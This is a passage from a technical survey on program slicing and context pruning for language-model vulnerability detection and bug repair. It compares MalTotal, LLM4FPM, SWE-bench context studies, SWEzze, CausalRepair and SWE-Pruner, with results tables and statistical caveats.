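The PrimeVul score comes from only 40 vulnerable and 40 safe functions. The system caught 18 of the vulnerable functions and raised no false alarms. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a harder version of the test, with 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions that share at least 80% of their text. Real code also contains far more safe functions than vulnerable ones. On PrimeVul data with a realistic imbalance, *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reports F1 scores of about 20% for the best models, against about 4% for random guessing. Simple measurements of the code did about as well as the language models.

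### MalTotal: full files, sliced lines or whole functions

MalTotal is a cleaner test because its model, DeepSeek-V3, was not fine-tuned for the task. The system looks for malicious code that attackers hide in open-source software (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MALTOTAL*). Malicious code is an easier starting point than an accidental flaw because it usually has to do something conspicuous, such as run a command, open a network connection or read private files.

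The system starts from a list of 2,147 built-in functions that can do such things, in five programming languages. It searches a repository for calls to them and uses each call as a slicing criterion. From there, it follows data and control dependences backwards and traces the chain of function calls to a depth of three. It drops slices that lie entirely inside others and merges any that share more than 30% of their combined lines. In one example, the merged slice joins a function that collects browser cookies to the two requests that send them to an address the attacker chose.

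For the ablation, Zhao and colleagues skipped the slicing and gave the model each suspicious file in full. The table shows percentages.

| Language | Full file: precision | Full file: recall | Full file: F1 | Slice: precision | Slice: recall | Slice: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 96.6 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| JavaScript | 93.1 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| Go | 95.8 | 85.0 | 90.1 | 95.9 | 87.5 | 91.5 |
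| Java | 95.5 | 84.0 | 89.4 | 97.1 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| PHP | 98.4 | 88.1 | 93.0 | 98.5 | 90.2 | 94.2 |

Slices raised F1 by 1.1 to 2.9 points, mostly through higher recall. The Python result is the most convincing, because its 5.7-point gain in recall means the model caught about 180 more of the 3,188 malicious packages. For Go, Java and PHP, the gains amount to two or three repositories each. In some languages, the choice of model mattered more than slicing. For JavaScript slices, F1 ranged from 84.5 with Gemini 3 Pro to 93.1 with GPT-4o.

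The saving in tokens was much larger. In 2,168 repositories, the full code came to 319 million tokens, the suspicious files to 118 million and the slices to 19 million. At DeepSeek's prices, these cost $86.25, $31.87 and $5.19 respectively. However, slicing increased the time per project from about 124 seconds, for finding and reading the suspicious files, to about 140.

An earlier trial by the same researchers makes slices look better than they are. They gave DeepSeek-V3 250 malicious samples as whole repositories, selected files or slices, and it missed 4.1%, 3.4% and 0.5%, respectively, of the samples it could process. But people had picked out the slices by hand, and the trial included no harmless samples, so a model that labelled everything malicious would have scored perfectly.

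When a slice reaches a function, MalTotal sends the model the whole function instead of only the sliced lines. Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with several alternatives in a separate test on 500 samples, which produced the most useful result for anyone designing a slicer.

| What the model received | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced lines only, all dependences | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.865 | 4,032 |
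| Whole functions, without following calls | 0.927 | 0.864 | 0.894 | 4,747 |
| Whole functions, following calls only | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.911 | 8,202 |
| Whole functions, calls and control dependences | 0.943 | 0.865 | 0.902 | 8,395 |
| Whole functions, calls and data dependences | 0.945 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 9,423 |
| Whole functions, all dependences | 0.952 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 9,613 |

Whole functions along the call chain scored almost eight points higher than bare lines but were 2.4 times as long. Extra length does not fully explain the difference, because whole functions without the call chain were only slightly longer than the bare lines and still scored about three points higher.

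Zhao and colleagues suggest that a slice's bare lines omit variable initialisations, loop conditions and developers' comments. Comments are never part of a slice, because they don't affect any value. The missing initialisations and loop conditions are harder to explain, since a correct backward slice keeps any that influence the criterion, as the invoice slice kept lines 2 and 5. Either Joern's graph lacked some dependences, and the whole function restored the missing lines, or the model needed code that did not influence the suspicious call.

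The second explanation is plausible because the question is about intent. A slice on a network request shows what the program sends and when, but an administrator's tool and a thief's tool can contain the same request, so a reader deciding whether it is malicious may also want to know what else the function does. The researchers did not test the two explanations separately.

Adding more context helped only up to a point. F1 rose from 0.910 at a call depth of one to 0.942 at a depth of three, then fell to 0.920 at a depth of five. The researchers attribute the drop to distraction from harmless code, although a two-point difference on 500 samples could also be chance.

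### One path at a time

An ordinary static slice covers every route to the criterion, so a model still has to work out which routes are dangerous. *Trace Gadgets* describes a method for Java web applications that separates the routes beforehand. Consider this simplified request handler:

```
if (request has "A")  p = request "A";
else                  p = "DEFAULT";
log("Database update");
runQuery(p);
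```

Slicing on `p` in the last line removes the logging call but keeps both branches. The new method also splits the result into two snippets. In one, user input reaches the database unchecked, which allows an attack called SQL injection. In the other, the program always sends the same harmless word.

The method first finds the functions that lie between a web request and a dangerous operation. It then steps through the compiled program without running it and copies the path at each two-way branch. An `if` with no `else` does not create a second path, and its condition stays in the final snippet. The method slices each path, merges the code from different functions into one function, and converts the result back into Java. The initial narrowing is essential because ten two-way branches in a row would produce 1,024 paths. Without it, the tool could process only 55% of cases.

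The researchers tested detection on the SQL injection cases in a benchmark from OWASP, a web security organisation. When given whole functions or ordinary slices, GPT-4o flagged every case as vulnerable, including the safe ones. With the new snippets, it flagged 95% of the vulnerable cases and 62% of the safe ones. Semgrep, a conventional scanner, flagged 86% and 60%. Their F1 scores were close, at 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Semgrep.

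Shorter input probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's improvement. On another set of test programs, the median input was 178 tokens for functions, 165 for ordinary slices and 118 for the new snippets, all very short for a modern model. The researchers suggest that many cases in the benchmark look vulnerable but contain a broken path, so the dangerous data never reaches the point where it could do harm. Stepping through the program exposes those breaks before the model reads the code. If so, GPT-4o improved because program analysis had already done part of the reasoning.

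They also tested directly how input length affects performance on code. Models had to predict the output of one function surrounded by more and more unrelated functions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, both now old, kept almost all of their accuracy. Phi-4, a small open model, fell from over 70% to around 10%. Slices may therefore help small models by shortening the input, and large ones mostly by selecting more relevant code.

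### Filtering false alarms with LLM4FPM

Developers also use slices to check warnings from conventional analysis tools, which report many problems that are not real. Each warning gives a file, line and column, which serve as the slicing criterion. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built LLM4FPM, which slices the code from the warning's location and prompts Qwen2.5-32B, without fine-tuning, to judge whether the problem is real. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also describes slicing the code for each warning before a model judges it.

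Chen and colleagues first found that Joern's standard graph omits dependences. In a small test program, `z` gets its value from `y`, which gets its value from `x`. Slicing on `z` kept the line that sets `z`, the condition above it and the line that sets `y`, but lost the assignment to `x`, the call to the function and the declarations. They added edges for calls, for nesting (such as an `if` and its `else`) and for variable declarations. Another part of LLM4FPM finds every file that the warning's code refers to, directly or indirectly, so the slicer can follow dependences across files.

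They tested both parts on 7,194 warnings from the Juliet suite, of which 6,094 were genuine and 1,100 were false alarms.

| Version | Accuracy | Genuine warnings rejected | False alarms not filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, without the search for related files | 90.2% | 139 | 569 |
| All related files in full, without slicing | 95.2% | 53 | 296 |
| Slices from all related files | 98.2% | 22 | 110 |

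Both parts helped, but leaving out the related files hurt performance more than leaving out the slicer. In one case, a function writes to position `data` of a ten-element array without checking whether `data` is too large. Another file sets `data` to 7, so a warning about an out-of-bounds write is false, but a model that reads only the function cannot know this. Forty of the unsliced inputs exceeded the context window, but even if the model had judged all of them correctly, accuracy without slicing would have been at most 95.7%. The test programs are synthetic, and the model may have seen them in training, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on real software.

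The researchers checked 50 warnings from eight popular C and C++ projects by hand and confirmed 43 as false alarms. LLM4FPM recognised 37 of the 43. None of the 50 was a confirmed bug, so the test could not measure how often the system dismisses real bugs. Some slices were still hundreds or thousands of lines long.

### What makes slicing hard in practice

The first difficulty is choosing the criterion when nobody has reported a flaw. Some tools use a fixed list of dangerous functions. Others compare vulnerable code with its patched version, but this works only after someone has found the flaw, and patches often contain unrelated changes. LLMxCPG's query model avoids both problems, but it often chose the wrong type of flaw.

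An agent can instead change the slicing criterion as it learns more. Lekssays (2026), in *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis*, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of Joern tools, including a slicer that it can call at any time. In one case, the agent started with a bug report for the XML library libxml2, listed the memory-copying calls in the faulty function, traced where the sizes came from and requested a slice. The slice showed that the sum of two string lengths could exceed the largest number the variable could hold, so the program would reserve too little memory. The agent's first patch closely matched the maintainers' own. Lekssays presents only case studies, with no benchmark and no comparison with an agent that lacks the slicer.

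Programmers often put a standard operation inside a function of their own, and a fixed list of function names misses these wrappers. *Enhancing Semantic Understanding in Pointer Analysis using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of `copy_args`, which reserves memory and copies data into it but has a name that no list would include. When Lekssays and colleagues ran Joern's predefined queries on the 50 samples from their expert review, the queries found none of the vulnerable ones.

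MalTotal handles wrappers in outside libraries by using a model to check each library function that a project uses. The model marked 694 of 27,746 such functions as sensitive, and without this step recall fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. *What Do They Fix?* (2025) describes another remedy. Its classifier, which sorts security patches by the type of bug they fix, reached 58.1% accuracy on conventional slices and 67.0% on slices with more carefully chosen dependences. Accuracy rose to 81.8% when the researchers also gave equivalent memory functions the same name and removed redundant changes.

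Pointers make it hard to tell which statements touch the same data. In C, the line `*p = 0` changes whatever `p` points to, which may be a variable the slicer is tracking. A slicer that assumes `p` could point anywhere keeps far too much code, and one that considers too few targets drops relevant lines. Names cause a similar problem in Python. After `run = os.system`, calling `run` executes a system command without `os.system` appearing in the call. MalTotal looks for such assignments, but its initial scan does not trace long chains of them, so an attacker could hide a call behind several renamings.

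A slicer can miss relevant code when the source does not fix which function a call will run. A C program can call a function through an address stored in a variable, and a Java program can choose a method by name at runtime. One of LLM4FPM's failures on real projects came from such a call in OpenSSL, where the slicer left out the function being called. Analysis can also miss relevant code when a program uses more than one language. MalTotal cannot follow data from Python into a C library, and it missed an attack in which the visible code only launched a separate PowerShell script.

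The most obvious slicing failures occur when a tool can't process the code. C files often contain `#ifdef` directives, which include or exclude lines depending on the machine the program is compiled for. Four of LLM4FPM's six failures on real projects occurred because Joern could not parse such code, so the slicer used the whole function instead. *Trace Gadgets* reports that its tool failed on 10.6% of the web entry points sampled from real applications. About half of these failures occurred because processing took more than five minutes, and most of the others involved Java's `throw` instruction, which the tool does not support.

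Some kinds of graph also require a project that compiles, as *Representation Matters* (2026) found when it prepared 107 C and C++ test cases. Code often doesn't compile while someone is still writing or debugging it. *SLICEMATE* (2025) argues for slicers that use a language model instead of a dependency graph, because they can handle incomplete code. However, their slices aren't based on dependences that a tool has computed from the program.

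## How much code does a model need to repair a bug?

A model repairing a bug has to write new code that fits the rest of the program, whereas a detector only has to decide whether code is safe. The repair model must see the exact text of the lines it will change, and it may also need definitions or callers from elsewhere. Researchers often use a setting called oracle localization, in which they show the model the code that the developers' own fix changed, so that its results don't depend on finding the right code first.

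### Whole files or edited lines in SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, but the developers' fixes change an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files.

In one setting, the model received the full text of every file that the fix changed. In another, it received only the edited lines of those files and 15 lines on either side. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the issues (about 110) with the whole files and 5.9% (about 136) with the shortened ones. The paper also reports a rise from 1.3% to 3.4% for GPT-4, but that comparison is less certain. The paper lists the same 1.3% score for GPT-4 Turbo on files found by keyword search, so the baseline may not be the whole edited files.

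These scores are now only of historical interest. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an agent that solved 97.8% of its attempts on a sample from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench. But the collapsed files, besides being shorter, showed the model where to make the change, and that advantage complicates later studies too.

### Edited code with and without the rest of the file

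Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, ran a more careful version of this comparison. He took all 71 issues in SWE-bench Verified whose fix changes at least two files, and dropped one because the developers' own patch failed its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to fix each issue from three different inputs:

- the files that the fix changes, in full
- the functions and other units that the fix edits, in full, with the rest of each file reduced to class skeletons and function signatures
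- the edited units, with nearly everything else deleted

The model had one attempt and could not run code, but it could correct its edit up to twice if the text it quoted did not match the file. Before the experiment, Sam-Bodden checked that every input contained the exact text needed to make the developers' change.

| Input | Issues resolved | Resolve rate | Average tokens of code | Tokens of code per resolved issue |
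|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 27.1% | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Edited code plus skeletons | 23 of 70 | 32.9% | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Edited code alone | 25 of 70 | 35.7% | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The skeletons did not help, although Sam-Bodden had predicted in writing, before collecting any data, that they would. The model resolved two fewer issues with them than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). It also had to correct its edits on 24 issues, compared with 15 when given the edited code alone, perhaps because it copied text from the skeletons that did not exist in the file.

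The seemingly larger lead of edited code over whole files rests on only eight of the 70 issues, because the two inputs gave the same outcome on the other 62. Edited code did better on seven of the eight and whole files on one. If each input were equally likely to do better on each of the eight, a split at least this lopsided would occur 7% of the time (p = 0.07). One more win for edited code would have lowered that to 3.9%, below the usual 5% threshold, so the result is weak evidence either way.

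The short inputs also reveal where to edit. Suppose the invoice function from the earlier example sits in a file with twenty others, and a customer reports a wrong amount. A model given the whole file has to work out which function is at fault, but giving it only `invoice_total` identifies the function for it. Sam-Bodden points out this asymmetry and does not claim that shorter inputs improve accuracy. A fair control would supply the whole files with the edited functions marked. The comparison between skeletons and edited code alone avoids this problem because both inputs contain the same hint, and it showed no difference.

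The third difficulty is that results can vary between identical runs. Sam-Bodden ran the edited-code version again with the same prompts and model. It resolved 23 issues instead of 25, and six of the 70 outcomes changed, about 9%. He had set the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most probable next token and so repeat its answer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, explain why this fails in practice. Servers process requests in batches and in parallel, and the rounding in their arithmetic can vary. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token.

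Two identical runs therefore disagreed on six issues, while whole files and edited code disagreed on eight. With the second run, the lead of edited code over whole files also falls from six issues to four. With so few issues, the shorter input could still be slightly worse. The token saving is much clearer, since whole files were 3.7 times as long. But whole files averaged only about 25,000 tokens, far fewer than the 64,000 that Raju and colleagues used to test single-response repair.

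In a follow-up, Sam-Bodden added an outline, averaging 215 tokens, of the calls that the edited functions make. The model resolved 26 issues with the outline and 23 without it. This was the only structural information in the study that seemed to help, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.375).

### Can a summary replace the code?

A developer might try to save even more tokens by describing code in prose. Sam-Bodden tested this with 15 classes from three Python projects. A model wrote three questions about each class's behaviour from its test file, so that the questions did not come from the text being compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them using either the source code or a shorter substitute, and a model from another company marked the answers.

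| What the model read | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 27 of 45 | 1,124 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 165 |
| Summary by a small Qwen model | 4 of 45 | 180 |
| Signatures and documentation strings | 6 of 45 | 212 |

Neither model's summaries led to a correct answer where the source code had not. The stronger model's summaries were no more useful than the small model's, so better writing did not help. The earlier one-sentence summary of the invoice function shows why, because it describes the calculation accurately but omits that the function writes the whole report to the log. A model could not use it to answer a question about logging.

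The summaries were limited to 180 tokens, about a sixth of the length of the source, and longer ones might have kept more detail. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. In an earlier pilot, the same model wrote the questions from the source code and marked the answers. Answers based on the source code scored 15 out of 15, and those based on the summaries scored zero.

### Code outside the edited files

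Sam-Bodden varied how much of the edited files the model saw but added no other files. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) added other files in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*. They gave GPT-5-mini the true location of each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and tried 61 combinations of files, functions and lines.

Supplying file contents mattered most, producing 15 to 17 times as many repairs as prompts with no files. Adding other relevant files usually helped further, and successful repairs were most common with about 6 to 10 relevant files. Files chosen by a language model worked better than files chosen by following import statements, and used fewer tokens.

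Static slices, and windows of ten lines on either side of the bug, often gave worse results than a list of the exact buggy lines. The prompt already included the full text of every chosen file, and the slice was a list of line ranges beside that text, so it made the input longer and the pointer to the bug less precise. The experiment did not test whether a slice can replace a file.

### Searching for a minimal sufficient context

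Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, measured how much outside code a repair needs by deleting code and checking whether a model could still fix the bug. They call an extract *sufficient* if the model, given the issue, the location of the fault and the extract, writes a patch that passes the tests. A sufficient extract is *minimal* if removing any single piece makes it insufficient.

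A slice, as Weiser defines it, preserves the values at a chosen point in the program. A minimal sufficient context instead preserves a model's ability to write a fix, so it depends on the model. It may not be the smallest possible extract, since removing two pieces together and adding another might give a shorter one.

To find such extracts, Jia and colleagues started with the code that a repair system called Agentless had retrieved for each issue, and split it into files, functions and blocks of statements. A genetic algorithm then tried different selections, combining and altering the most promising ones until one led to a successful repair. They reduced that selection with delta debugging, which repeatedly removes parts and keeps each removal that does not break the result, starting with whole files, then functions, then blocks. Because a model's answers vary, they generated several patches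 for each selection and counted it as sufficient if at least half passed the tests.

The search produced extracts for 3,157 of 10,000 issues from SWE-Smith, a large training set. On average, the model needed 4.15 of the 49.6 retrieved pieces, or 8.4%. The share was above 11% when the search had retrieved at most 20 pieces and below 2% when it had retrieved more than 200. The model needed data classes and type definitions most often, in 39.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% for general utility functions. These figures describe only the bugs for which the search succeeded, and only one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

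The needed code can look unrelated to the bug. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib miscalculated the resolution of figures on Mac computers. A useful clue was a line in a method called `resize`:

`scale = self.figure.dpi / self.device_pixel_ratio`

This line shows how the program relates the two quantities, so GPT-5.2 could use it to work out the correct resolution. Two other compression tools dropped the line or most of the code around it, and the patches written from their output failed.

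The search needs the developers' fix and the tests, so nobody can use it on an unsolved bug. Jia and colleagues used its results to train SWEzze, a small model that scores each retrieved piece of code and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They tested SWEzze on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, which were not in the training data. The table shows how many issues each repair model resolved.

| Supporting code | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GPT-5.2 |
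|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the issue and the suspected location | 231 | 193 | 262 |
| Everything that Agentless retrieved | 239 | 200 | 266 |
| SWEzze's selection, about six times shorter | 261 | 210 | 289 |

Adding all the retrieved code resolved only four to eight more issues than adding none. Adding only SWEzze's selection from that code resolved 10 to 23 more issues than adding all of it, a gain of 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points. Most plausibly, the retrieved code contains both useful and distracting pieces, whose effects nearly cancel out.

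This comparison avoids the flaw in the whole-file tests because every version received the same suspected location, found by a realistic search. The gains are still close to the ordinary variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. The gap between the best and worst run of one configuration ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points in some cases. If each result here had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two would be about 2.1. The smallest gain could therefore easily be chance, and the larger two are about twice that standard deviation. All three differences are positive, so a real benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

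Shortening the retrieved code can also prevent a model from fixing a bug. Jia and colleagues examined 30 issues that GPT-5.2 solved with all the retrieved code but not with a shortened version. The compression had broken the structure of the code in 17 of them, failed to distinguish between similar pieces of code in eight, and kept misleading code in five.

### Slicing the failing test and the program

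Another way to choose the code is to run a failing test and see which statements took part in the failure. *CausalRepair* describes a system for Java that does this. It starts from the faulty function and a failing test, and builds its extract in two stages.

The first stage shortens the test. A test function often checks many unrelated things, so the system keeps only a static backward slice from the line that failed, plus any helper methods and fields that the slice uses. The second stage runs the program on the shortened test, records every statement that executes, and computes a dynamic backward slice from the failure. The resulting lines are scattered, so the system puts them back inside their classes and methods and restores comments, file names and line numbers, which makes the extract somewhat larger than a strict slice.

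One bug in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, shows why both stages matter. The library's `StrBuilder` class stores text in an array that can be longer than the text itself, and `size` records how much of the array is in use. A test deletes the word "three" and then searches for it. Deleting the word reduces `size` but leaves the old characters at the end of the array. The search method checks the whole array, so it finds the deleted word at position 6 instead of returning −1.

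The failed check alone does not show a model that the test deleted anything. A large static extract includes the variable `size`, but the statement that reduces it is hard to find among unrelated code. The two slices show the deletion and the statement `size -= len`, which together explain the failure.

The system correctly fixed 313 of the 483 single-function bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. The model it uses, DeepSeek-V3, fixed 157 without the slices or feedback from tests. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system.

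| Version | Bugs fixed correctly |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 313 |
| Whole test function instead of its slice | 282 |
| Only the failing line and error message, without the rest of the test | 193 |
| No slice of the program | 230 |
| No repeated attempts using test results | 255 |
| No search for alternatives to the first patch that passes | 260 |

Only the second row compares a slice with the full text it came from, and 31 more bugs were repaired with the slice. Cutting the test to one line reduced the number of repaired bugs by 120, so leaving out needed parts of the test did almost four times as much harm as including unneeded ones.

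In the fourth row, the model repaired 83 fewer bugs when the researchers removed the program slice without replacing it. This shows that code from outside the faulty function helps, but not that a slice is better than the whole files, because the study didn't compare the two.

Defects4J is old enough that models may have seen its fixes in training. On a version whose code was rewritten without changing its behaviour, the system fixed 289 bugs, while the plain model fixed 97. The assumption that the system already knows which function is faulty matters more. When a standard tool had to find the fault, the system fixed 232 bugs on the original benchmark instead of 313. The system also needs a failing test, which many bug reports do not include.

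### Explaining the failure instead of shortening the code

Running the program may help more by showing how the failure happens than by removing code. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, left the repository intact and added a short explanation to the issue. They ran passing and failing tests, recorded details such as which conditions held and how values compared, and listed up to ten that best separated the failing runs from the passing runs, in the order they occurred.

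One paper's introductory example is a function that should return the middle of three numbers. The faulty line also runs in a passing test, so identifying the line does not explain the error. It helps more to know that the failing run reaches that line when `y` is smaller than `x`.

On SWE-bench Lite, five repair agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 resolved an average of 48.5% of the issues without the explanations and 70.9% with them. When the agents ran on Qwen3.5, the average rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. These gains are far larger than the variation between runs. One agent running on Qwen3.5 resolved 114 to 121 issues in three runs without the explanations and 196 to 201 in three runs with them.

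Smytzek and colleagues also tested what made the explanations helpful. Explanations taken from other bugs in the same project gave no benefit. Keeping only the locations removed most of the gain, as did putting the steps in random order. The test output alone produced 40% of the gain for the one agent they tried it on.

The explanations come from the developers' tests, which also decide whether an issue counts as resolved. Three of the agents never see those tests, so the explanations could inflate their scores. But RepairAgent, which can run the tests with or without the explanations, improved from 44.3% to 89.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5, so access to the tests does not account for the whole effect. The explanations take few resources to use, but producing them takes a median of 40 minutes of computing time per issue.

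### Which gains remain

Search errors can outweigh the gains from trimming. In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on 300 recent issues, each from a different project. The table shows the resolve rates for different ways of choosing the code.

| Code supplied | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Whole files found by keyword search | 34.3% | 34.0% |
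| Whole files that the model named, plus short excerpts | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| Whole files that the fix changes | 49.3% | 46.3% |

GPT-5.6 scored 15 points lower with files found by keyword search than with the right files, a drop more than three times the largest gain from SWEzze. In 29% of the issues, keyword search found none of the files that needed changing. Models that chose their own files did much better, and Claude Opus 5 did as well with the files it chose as with the right files.

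Finding the right place does not guarantee a repair either. In *RGFL* (2026), a repair system had chosen the wrong lines in 175 of the issues it failed to fix. When given the correct lines, it fixed 33 of these issues. Some of those 33 fixes may be luck, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any new information.

Narrow extracts also depend more on accurate search. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) notes that a model with a whole file can recover when a search tool points to the wrong function, but a model that may rewrite only that function cannot. Results obtained with oracle localization don't reflect this risk, so they overstate how well very short inputs would work in practice.

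Giving a model only the code to be edited, instead of whole files, shows no accuracy gain after accounting for location hints and noise. The input behind SWE-bench's early result also hinted at the bug's location, and nobody has repeated Sam-Bodden's comparison often enough to detect a small effect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an experiment on SWE-bench Verified needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1. Location hints don't explain SWEzze's advantage, which probably reflects a real but small benefit. They also don't explain the advantage of slicing a test over sending all of it, because the faulty function was given in both versions, but that result comes from a single count of bugs for each version.

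Explaining a failure gives the only large gain that holds up in repeated runs, and it requires a test that reproduces the bug. Without such a test, the best-supported benefit of a short extract is that it uses fewer tokens. A developer who already knows where the fault is can send the functions that need editing for about a quarter of the tokens, and there is no sign in Sam-Bodden's results that this makes the repair less likely to succeed.

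## Can a trained filter pick out the relevant lines?

An agent usually starts without knowing which functions need editing, so it has to read a lot of code to find them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, measured how a simple agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its tokens on SWE-bench Verified. Reading and searching files took 76.1% of them, running programs 12.1% and editing 11.8%. With GLM 4.6, the reading share was 67.5%. Reading uses so many tokens partly because the agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so a file it opens early is counted again at each later step.

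A conventional slicer is little help to an agent exploring a repository, because the slicer needs a slicing criterion and the agent has only a question, such as how the program handles time zones. Several groups have therefore trained small models to prune the context by deleting lines irrelevant to the question before the agent reads them.

### How SWE-Pruner scores a line

SWE-Pruner sits between the agent and its file-reading commands.

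1. The agent adds a question to a command, such as "How does this function calculate the amount due?" If it adds none, it gets the full output.
2. The command runs as usual, and the pruner intercepts any output longer than 500 characters.
3. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the question and the output together and gives each token a relevance score.
4. The pruner averages the scores on each line and keeps the lines whose average exceeds 0.5.

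The score of line j is

s̄ⱼ = (1/|Tⱼ|) Σ sₜ

where Tⱼ is the set of tokens on the line and the sum runs over those tokens. The average stops one high-scoring token from saving an otherwise irrelevant line. The table applies the formula to three lines of the invoice function, with scores invented for illustration.

| Line | Token scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: `for name, qty, price in items:` | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40 | Deleted |
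| 9: `total = total * 0.95` | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.80 | Kept |
| 11: `report = report + f"Total due: {total:.2f}\n"` | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.54 | Kept |

With these scores, the filter keeps line 11 and drops line 5, two mistakes that a slicer would avoid. The small model reads the whole function and could learn to score line 5 highly, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

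Relevance has a looser meaning in the training data than in slicing, because a line counts as relevant if a language model cited it. A larger model wrote questions about code from GitHub, answered them and cited the lines it had used, which were then labelled as the lines to keep. Another model rejected the poor examples, leaving 61,184.

Removing whole lines rather than individual tokens protects the code's structure. Wang and colleagues compressed the inputs of a code-completion test and checked how many still parsed. After LLMLingua-2 deleted individual tokens, 0.29% did. After SWE-Pruner trimmed functions that a search had already selected, 87.3% did, compared with 92.3% before the trimming.

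### Fewer tokens, about the same number of fixes

The main test used all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent model | Pruning | Issues solved | Tokens per issue | Steps per issue | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 353 | 911,000 | 51.0 | $0.504 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 360 | 701,000 | 41.7 | $0.369 |
| GLM 4.6 | None | 277 | 791,000 | 49.3 | $0.055 |
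| GLM 4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 283 | 488,000 | 36.6 | $0.035 |

Token use fell by 23.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 38.3% with GLM 4.6. Wang and colleagues also report a 39% reduction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without explaining the difference. The 23.1% figure is safer to use because it matches the token totals.

The gains of seven and six solved issues could plausibly be noise. If about 9% of outcomes change between identical runs, as Sam-Bodden found, about 45 of the 500 would change here. If each were equally likely to change in either direction, the totals of two runs would typically differ by six or seven issues even without pruning.

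Most of the token savings came from agents taking fewer steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, steps fell by 18% and tokens per step by 6%. Wang and colleagues think agents took fewer steps because the cleaner context made them more decisive.

The agent's instructions may also explain some of the saving. They advised the pruned agent to read whole files instead of searching first, and told it that it had "only one chance, no tests, no retry". An agent that obeys will skip writing and running tests. In one of the two issues that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the unpruned agent wrote temporary test scripts and the pruned agent did not. The paper includes only the pruned agent's instructions. If the unpruned agent's instructions lacked the line about tests, some of the saving did not come from pruning.

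On a sample of 50 issues, the agent solved 31 without pruning and 32 with SWE-Pruner. Agents using summaries, retrieved chunks, LLMLingua-2 or the code compressor LongCodeZip solved 25 to 28.

An agent can recover a deleted line by rereading the file without a question, as the instructions suggest. In a code-completion test that allowed no second look, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 40.5% of lines exactly right with the full code, 31.5% after SWE-Pruner had cut the code to about a fifth, and 13.5% with no code. On LongCodeBench's multiple-choice questions, pruning raised the same model's accuracy from 54.1% to 59.5%. Judging by the scores, there were only about 110 questions, so the gain is about six answers.

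### Two reasons to keep a line

In the invented example, the filter removed line 5 because the line looked unimportant by itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team, argue in *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* that errors of this kind result from SWE-Pruner's design. They describe a single-score pruner that, given a question about token validation, keeps the body of the right function but deletes the imports, the class header and an `except` clause.

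SWE-Pruner is trained with a conditional random field, which scores a whole sequence of keep-or-delete labels and learns how often neighbouring labels match. Relevant function bodies are unbroken runs of lines, but the imports and headers they rely on are scattered single lines. The same learned weights have to handle both patterns, and Wang and colleagues argue that they favour the runs.

One score per line is not enough when one line depends on another. Suppose there is a penalty of λ for keeping any line and a larger penalty M for keeping a line without the line it depends on. If line 6 depends on line 5, keeping line 5 is worth M − λ when line 6 is kept and −λ when line 6 is dropped, so no fixed score for line 5 can be right in both cases.

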